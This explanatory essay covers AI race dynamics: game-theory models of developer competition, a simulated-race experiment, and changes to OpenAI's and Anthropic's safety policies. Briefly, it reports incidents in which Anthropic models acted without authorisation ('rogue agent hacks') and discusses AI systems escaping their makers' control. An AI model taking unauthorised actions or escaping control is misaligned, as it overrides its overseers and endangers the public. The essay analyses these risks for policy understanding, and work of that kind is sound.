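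The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the risk is higher. If they discount future profits by about 15 percent a year, the formulas allow a lag of about a year when the yearly risk is 5.5 percent, but only about ten weeks when it is 5.1 percent. Above 10 percent, they can keep pacing however long the lag is. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for more than three months before the public got a similar model, so real lags are long enough to matter when the case for pacing is weak. Evaluators working inside the companies could shorten these lags.

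But faster news about rivals doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only permanently, and that learn of a rival's decision to stop after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it is short, each firm is tempted to let the other stop first, because it won't have to wait long for confirmation. So when the firms only partly trust each other, faster news can prevent them from both stopping immediately. Once the news is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

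### When danger makes no difference

In Tan's much bleaker model, first published in December 2025, danger doesn't deter racing at all. The payoffs show why.

The first developer to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the other developer gets a share *S*. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

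Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and would cost each developer 200 if it went wrong, and the follower gets none of its value. Leading then beats following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects to gain overall only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so both hurry to lead. Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so it only widens the range in which developers race towards an expected loss.

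This result depends on what happens to a developer that holds back. In Tan's comparison, if one developer holds back, the other deploys with the same chance of disaster. The comparison doesn't count the safety research they could do if both waited. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first survives, and a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, holding back can make a developer safer, because firms advance in small steps and can respond to each other.

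The suicide region also depends on the winner taking nearly all of the prize. By Tan's formulas, the region in the example would disappear if the follower got about 44 percent.

Tan argues that models in which danger leads to restraint describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. So far, AI companies have released one model after another, and those that came second have stayed in business, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. Tan's would fit better near the end of a race, if developers came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the next system would decide the race.

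Tan's model has a worse result for developers that think they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability *π*₁ and its rival's with probability *π*₂, the disaster terms no longer cancel. The developer has an extra reason to go first, worth *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium is larger the more the developer fears a disaster. In the example, a developer that gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent has a premium of 20. That is twice the cost of deployment, so the developer would rush to deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it.

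If the developer is right about both systems, and one of them is certain to come first, going first reduces the danger from 30 to 20 percent. But if its rival also believes its own system is the safer one, both deploy sooner and have less time to make their systems safe.

### When developers disagree about the danger

Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may then decide the outcome. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to act.

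The curse gets worse as the number of developers grows. Suppose a system is too dangerous to deploy, but each developer that could build it has a 15 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance that somebody deploys it is 15 percent. With five whose mistakes are independent, it is about 56 percent, and with ten it is about 80 percent. Developers read the same research, so they would often make the same mistakes, and the risk would grow more slowly than this. But they choose their own staff and tests, which makes shared mistakes less likely, and companies that entered because AGI looked profitable may start with lower estimates of the danger than the early founders had.

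Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same view of the danger. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one firm puts the yearly risk above the threshold at 12 percent and the other puts it at 3 percent. The worried firm would slow down while it was in front, and the other would catch up and keep going past the threshold. The worried firm then couldn't reduce the risk by going slowly, because the risk depends on whoever is in front. If it cared only about profit, it would start racing too. A safety-focused firm might refuse, but the less worried firm would still set the pace.

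A firm needs to know what its rival has built and how dangerous the rival thinks it is. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too. *Racing to Ruin* shows why such statements matter only if rivals believe them. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that both firms would be better off stopping at once, but each suspects that the other will never stop. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are willing to stop. With more trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With a great deal of trust, they are very unlikely to race forever. A rival that sees no danger behaves like one that will never stop, so honest disagreement about the risk can be as damaging as bad faith.

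Developers may also respond differently to the same fear because one is ahead. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. Each pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, but the leader and the laggard have different thresholds. In a scenario they call "Subversion", the leader is likely to win anyway and pauses out of caution, while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

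A simple calculation shows how much the laggard's estimate of the risk matters. It assumes that a safe victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, that the leader has paused, and that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the laggard accepts the 15 percent figure, it will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it thinks the risk is only 3 percent, that ratio would have to exceed 32 to stop it. A government that thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction would pause in either case, but one that imagines a very expensive accident might race in both.

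Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Wider belief that AGI is near could therefore make a pause harder unless fear of the danger spread with it. They think this fear is spreading, and cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Tan doubts that even a serious accident would slow the race if the winner still stood to take everything. An accident might frighten most developers into stopping, but one might still continue because it blamed a competitor's carelessness and trusted its own system.

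## Whether competition reduces safety work in practice

Most race models predict that competition makes developers less careful, and many experts agree. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to between 5 and 10 percent. But these are beliefs about the future, and some of the experts may have based them on the same race models.

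### What would count as evidence

Suppose a company tests one model for six months and, after a rival appears, tests the next for one month. Competition may be the reason, but the company may also have automated its tests, dropped some that never revealed anything, or changed less in the new model. To attribute the shorter testing to competition, a researcher would have to estimate how long the company would have tested the second model without the rival.

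A researcher could test whether competition reduces safety work by finding a surprise that threatened some companies and not others. If a rival's release endangered one company's main product, and only that company then cut its testing, competition would be the most likely explanation. The researcher would need figures for staff hours, computing power and delays from before and after the surprise, which companies rarely publish. The leading AI companies also compete with one another, so a surprise such as DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 affects them all and leaves none for comparison.

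Internal records could also help, such as a memo ordering staff to skip a test because a rival was about to launch. The story of ChatGPT's release, which OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour about Anthropic, is good evidence that competition brought a release forward, but it doesn't show which tests OpenAI would have run with more time.

"Less safety work" can also mean a smaller total, a smaller share of the company's budget, or too little for the danger. The total can rise while the share falls, and even if both rise, the work may still be too little. For example, a company whose chatbot can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need filters against weapons questions. If its next model can help someone make one, the company may double its spending on safety and still be less safe than before.

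### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) avoided the problem of missing records by creating their own race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Of the participants they analysed, 44 percent were from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland.

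Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, two unsafe players earned 2 each, and an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 while the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

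A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The table gives a player's expected earnings under these rules in a race of nine rounds.

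| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Player chooses Unsafe once, opponent never does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 99 |

In the two riskier groups, a pair did far better if both players stayed safe. But one Unsafe round was enough to take the whole prize from an opponent who stayed safe, and it carried at most a 10 percent risk of a setback in a nine-round race, or 18 percent if the race ended after five rounds. Even a cautious player therefore had a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once, and participants in all three groups chose it often.

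Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The two groups behaved almost identically, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would affect how often people chose Unsafe, but they found no such effect.

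The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the early results. That group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. People therefore responded to the difference between a small risk and a large one, but not between a large risk and a very large one.

The opponent's last move better predicted participants' choices. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as if the opponent had chosen Safe. At those odds, someone who chose Unsafe half the time after an opponent's Safe move would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

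The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. (A player needs two Unsafe rounds to gain one step on a safe opponent.) If falling behind had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about 5 percent of the time. That figure rose to 11 percent when the researchers excluded first-round choices. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler calculation that estimated one effect across all situations, those in front were also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this may be due to chance.

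Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and researchers who search for enough patterns will find some by chance. The effect of the opponent's last move was also smaller in the kind of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive throughout. In that analysis, when a participant had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of the participant choosing Unsafe next by only about a third. Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

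### From the game to companies

Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can show how people in a race respond to one another, but not whether the race made them less careful. To test that, the researchers would need some participants to develop the technology alone or compete for a smaller prize.

A setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk. An AI disaster could hurt millions of people outside the company that caused it, so a company might accept risks it would refuse if it bore all the harm. But a company also has customers, a reputation and employees who can object, which may make it more cautious than participants who made about nine decisions against a stranger.

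Participants could see their opponent's choice in every round. AI companies can see when a rival releases a model, but often can't see which tests the rival skipped. They may therefore copy one another less than the participants did, or react to rumours. The finding about copying is still the most relevant to companies, because some have written policies that let them be less careful if a rival is careless.

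### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy on models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability, such as one that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

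The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It may then change its safeguards only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and remains more protective than the other developer. The company says the rival's release could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

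The reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If a rival's model already explains how to make a weapon, a terrorist refused by OpenAI's model can use the rival's instead, so OpenAI's refusal prevents less harm. The reasoning works badly for a system that might escape its makers' control. A rival's dangerous system doesn't make OpenAI's less likely to escape, and two such systems are more dangerous than one. The clause nevertheless covers self-improving AI as well as weapons and hacking.

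OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer keeps it from becoming the least careful company. But if several companies had the same clause, one reckless developer could allow all of them to lower their safeguards most of the way to its level. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would decide for itself whether it met the condition, and the risk added by each reduction would look small beside the danger the reckless developer had already created.

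Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety advisers are to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this publicly. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers European legal requirements, OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop the *Preparedness Framework*.

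### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

The first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. An example was a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exception was broader: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

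On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the implied promise altogether. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The danger depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do their research on safety. The policy says this situation hasn't yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

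Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had become dangerous, so it couldn't use them to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth. Companies might also be unable to provide some future safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

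In an interview with TIME that Futurism quotes, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said he didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The news site Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

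| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |

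Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay while doing so.

None of these promises to delay applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. A promise would matter most in that situation, which is likely because only weeks or a few months separate the leading American companies. The policy commits Anthropic to be careful mainly when it is well ahead or its rivals are careful too, and it doesn't define a "significant lead". Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in April.

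Williams and Freund say the change reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy would have required more capable models to have security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. That level of security is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

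They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in use, and they had always doubted that it would pause. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous, because the admission could have forced it to stop. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their remaining worry is that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Eleven others had adopted similar policies since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to admit the situation, but argues that breaking promises harms a company even when it has a strong reason.

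Anthropic's explanation is unusually direct evidence, because a company has few reasons to admit that competition is making it promise less. But it is only the company's own account, and blaming rivals is more comfortable than saying that safety has become too expensive. Even without rivals, Anthropic would have had ambiguous tests and security that nobody knows how to build. Competition helped lead Anthropic to withdraw a promise about future models, but its existing safeguards stayed in place.

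### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The best-known report of competition reducing safety work appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025, and *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces it. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said its tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a more capable model. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures" from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

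The article also reported that OpenAI had promised a particularly demanding test of how much its models could help someone make a virus more transmissible. The test involved giving specially trained versions of the models extra biological information. OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. It also ran some safety tests on versions that it improved further before release.

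OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. It said there was no agreed method for testing specially trained versions, that its own methods were the best available, and that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The *Preparedness Framework*, published a few days after the article, gives a technical reason for shorter tests. OpenAI could now improve its models more often, sometimes without much new training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It planned to check those tests with occasional slower investigations by experts.

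Both explanations could be right. A company that releases one model a year and tests it for six months spends 26 weeks on testing. If it instead releases ten models and tests each for two weeks, it spends 20 weeks, only a little less in total, although each model gets less than a tenth of the time. Two weeks may be enough when a new model differs only slightly from the last. But companies may also release models more often because their rivals do, so the technical reason could itself result from competition.

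The extra time seems to have been useful. One GPT-4 tester said that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Automated tests might find the same problems sooner, but they are less likely to find one that nobody thought to look for.

Several news sites repeated the story, including The Decoder in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Both relied on the Financial Times, so they aren't independent evidence. The evidence comes mainly from eight people, most of them anonymous, but they had close knowledge of the company's testing, and OpenAI's reply confirmed that testing had become shorter.

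### How much computing power goes to safety

A company's spending would be better evidence than its promises, but few traceable figures exist. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions one of the few public commitments. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

That promise doesn't show what OpenAI actually spent. It also covered only a share of the computing power the company had in 2023, so OpenAI could keep it while safety received a smaller share of a growing total each year. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its original supply would be only 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

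In Gan's model, a laboratory uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, 50 percent for making models more capable and 45 percent for serving customers. These percentages are assumptions, not measurements of what companies do. Gan also cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure doesn't separate safety from other research. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use.

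Even with full figures for computing power or staff, certain projects would be hard to classify, because some safety research, like OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, also improves the product.

Researchers also disagree about how large the share should be. Gan cites a group of scientists, led by Yoshua Bengio, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's model, the right amount depends on how dangerous the technology is and where the computing power for safety work comes from. If a laboratory takes it from customers, they get a worse service, but the pace of research doesn't change, so the laboratory can do more safety work without falling behind technically. Taking a moderate amount from customers and using much of it early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another.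 These are conditional scenarios, not forecasts, but they show how a company could greatly increase its safety work and still leave a large risk.

### Safety work that grew while competition increased

Anthropic argues that its first policy made it do safety work it might otherwise have neglected. To meet its own rules, it developed filters that check users' requests and its models' answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using these safeguards in May 2025, a month after the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's shorter tests. Anthropic found the cost reasonable.

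Other companies increased their safety work too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires staff to write reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and on its safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges there that these reports parallel Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring companies to publish such policies. Anthropic's new policy adds a risk report every three to six months, which must also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks.

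Companies have also held models back. Anthropic waited longer than its estimated six-week lead over OpenAI to give the public a model like Mythos Preview, though its staff could use Mythos Preview in the meantime. In November, it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

All this contradicts the simple prediction that safety work shrinks as competition increases. It doesn't prove that competition is harmless, because safety work might have grown even faster without it. Companies also had a strong reason to expand safety work that had nothing to do with rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable of causing severe harm in areas such as biology and hacking, but that it expected this to change soon. Companies that had needed almost no safeguards against such harm would therefore soon need many, and their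 safety work could grow quickly and still fall behind the danger.

One way to judge whether competition has reduced safety work is to compare what Anthropic's policy says the company plans to do at each level of danger with what it says the whole industry ought to do. For current dangers the two are close, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations. METR agreed in its October review that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's July models was low. For AI that can greatly accelerate research, Anthropic plans to record and monitor all its important development work, test its models' behaviour more systematically and start ambitious research on security. But it recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that no user could cause a catastrophe with such a system, even with a powerful government's help, that no employee could, including the chief executive,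 and that the AI itself is unlikely to cause one.

Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will meet this standard on its own. Part of the problem is technical, since nobody yet knows how to protect a model from the most capable governments. A developer without rivals could wait until someone solved this, but Anthropic promises to wait only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are being careful too.

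## Whether a careful developer can raise standards or slow the field

A company that can't risk slowing down alone may still be able to make its rivals more careful, or persuade everyone to slow down together. If either worked, it would matter less who built AGI first.

### The race to the top

The "race to the top" that Amodei described in November 2026 is meant to spread good practices through competition, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, if three engineers turn down jobs at another company and tell its managers they chose Anthropic because it lets outside evaluators in, those managers have a business reason to do the same, even if they never think about catastrophe.

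To bring this about, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they rejected. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and he hopes that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

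Most race models assume that care makes a developer less competitive. Amodei thinks it can also attract staff and customers, which would give even a rival indifferent to safety a reason to be careful. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he doesn't say which practice drew recruits, calling it only "X", so outsiders can't check his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic applicants may name a practice to show that they would fit in. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

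The hiring effect is probably weaker for more burdensome precautions. Publishing a safety report hurts a rival much less than losing several good engineers would, but delaying a model by six months could make the rival lose the race.

### Which practices have spread

Written safety policies are the best example of a practice that spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies like Anthropic's within months, and many other companies followed. But a company can adopt such a policy without being willing to stop development, and in February 2026 Anthropic itself withdrew its implied promise to pause.

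Outside evaluation may be spreading too. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Later that month six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei describes the accord as a similar step. But it doesn't require employee-like access, and a run of alarming accidents before the signing may have influenced the companies more than Anthropic's example did.

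*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation. Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. Both companies had frightening accidents of their own, so each had reason to pause without the other's example.

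Anthropic's limits on military use didn't spread to its main rival, OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reports that the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that OpenAI made its own deal with the government on 28 February. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT and rewarded Anthropic by moving to Claude, as Amodei's theory predicts, but OpenAI had the military contract.

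These few cases suggest that rivals copy practices that cost them little, but are much less willing to follow a developer in turning down revenue that someone else could earn.

### Whether a careful company has to lead

Amodei concedes that leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he adds that a company can still raise standards without leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for Anthropic's strategy. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so in his view the company encourages its rivals to hurry while raising their standards to a level that is still too low, which it could also do from second place.

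Amodei compares the risk with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Comparing the risk with what it would be if Anthropic moved more slowly can give a different answer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic. If Anthropic leads, its example lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and its speed adds 3, which brings the risk to 18 percent. If it stays a close second, its example lowers the risk by 4 points and its speed adds 1, which brings the risk to 17 percent. If Anthropic then took the lead, it would be right that it had made the world safer, but Mowshowitz would still be right that it should have gone more slowly.

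These numbers are invented, and a company can't choose its place so precisely. One that aims for second may end up fifth, with less money and fewer recruits. But the leading American companies are already so close that first place probably brings only slightly more influence than second.

### Helping a rival instead of racing it

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a competition without enough time for safety. The company said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

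In a race between two developers, the trailing one joining the leader would remove the pressure. The leader could spend as long as it liked on safety, with the other's staff and chips to help. With more developers, this would remove only one rival. In the earlier example, the leader needs six months for safety, and each rival has a 20 percent chance of being less than six months behind. Against five rivals, the leader has a 33 percent chance of having enough time. If one of them joins the leader, that rises to 41 percent.

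OpenAI has not used the promise, and the wording makes it easy to avoid. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and Tan's description of Altman, Musk and Amodei suggests that each trusts his own company most. The rival must also be close to AGI before OpenAI is. When companies are only months apart, one that gives a rival an even chance of success within two years will probably give itself a similar chance. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence. A company that believes this will be reluctant to step aside.

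Short timelines have made the trigger easier to reach. In 2018 few people would have given any project an even chance of building AGI within two years. By January 2025 Altman and Amodei both expected AGI within three years. But the same beliefs had brought investors and enormous spending plans to OpenAI, which made stepping aside far more expensive than in 2018.

OpenAI left its 2018 charter's promise to help another project build AGI first out of the principles it published in April 2026. According to Desmarais, it now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Helping a single project build AGI first would be hard to reconcile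 with that view. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, but a rival could not count on OpenAI to keep the promise.

### Slowing down alone

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, that no accident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. More than 100 staff also moved to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

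Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, estimated that the median delay to dangerous capabilities would be only two or three days, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and look for better methods, so they will know more when the big run starts in January than they would have in November.

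Getting the new model six weeks late can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the model would make Anthropic's researchers 5 percent more productive. If they get it 42 days late, they lose 5 percent of 42 days' work, or about two days. The 5 percent is invented, and the AI Futures Project used a more complicated calculation.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Customers may get the new model six weeks late, which matters to a company whose rivals could release theirs in the meantime. But if Anthropic's research barely slows, the world gains little time before AI becomes dangerous, and Anthropic gives up much less than six weeks of its technical lead. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work Anthropic does during it, since a stolen model could do harm however fast the company's research was moving.

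Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. This shorter wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and holds back the AI that would be doing the research.

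Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing pretraining, though evaluators with employee-like access could check. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing, somebody inside would probably expose it.

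A third reader explained why a company might slow down a little but refuse to stop. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic hurries and only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. This repeats the argument for building AGI first, and it depends on those two guesses. But it also gives Anthropic a reason to want a rule that slows everyone.

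### How much more a common rule could achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan compares one laboratory slowing down alone with laboratories slowing down together. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each also puts 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

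When the three laboratories race, each spends 50 percent on capability research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same share for all three, their joint payoff is highest when that share is 0.06 percent. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent.

A share of 0.06 percent is nearly a complete halt at first. But Gan assumes that each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the laboratory's entire supply at the start.

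Delay helps in the model because safety research accumulates, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. Delay also adds danger, because the world spends longer with whatever dangerous AI models already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the "value of a month".

Laboratories race because one that arrives a month later loses about 2.75 percent. It loses 0.25 percent because it values future profits slightly less than present ones, and about 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market, which is called the contest effect.

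On the other side, its delay makes a catastrophe less likely. That protects all three laboratories' businesses, but the laboratory counts only its own third of the benefit. This is the shared-hazard effect. Because the laboratory counts only a third, the value of a month has to be at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before waiting pays. (These are percentages of hazard, a rate that adds up over time, and not percentage points off the final risk.)

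Under a common rule, all three arrive later together, so none loses its place, and they count the whole benefit. A month then has to be worth only 0.25 percent. For *N* laboratories, the two requirements are:

Racing: *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Common rule: *r*

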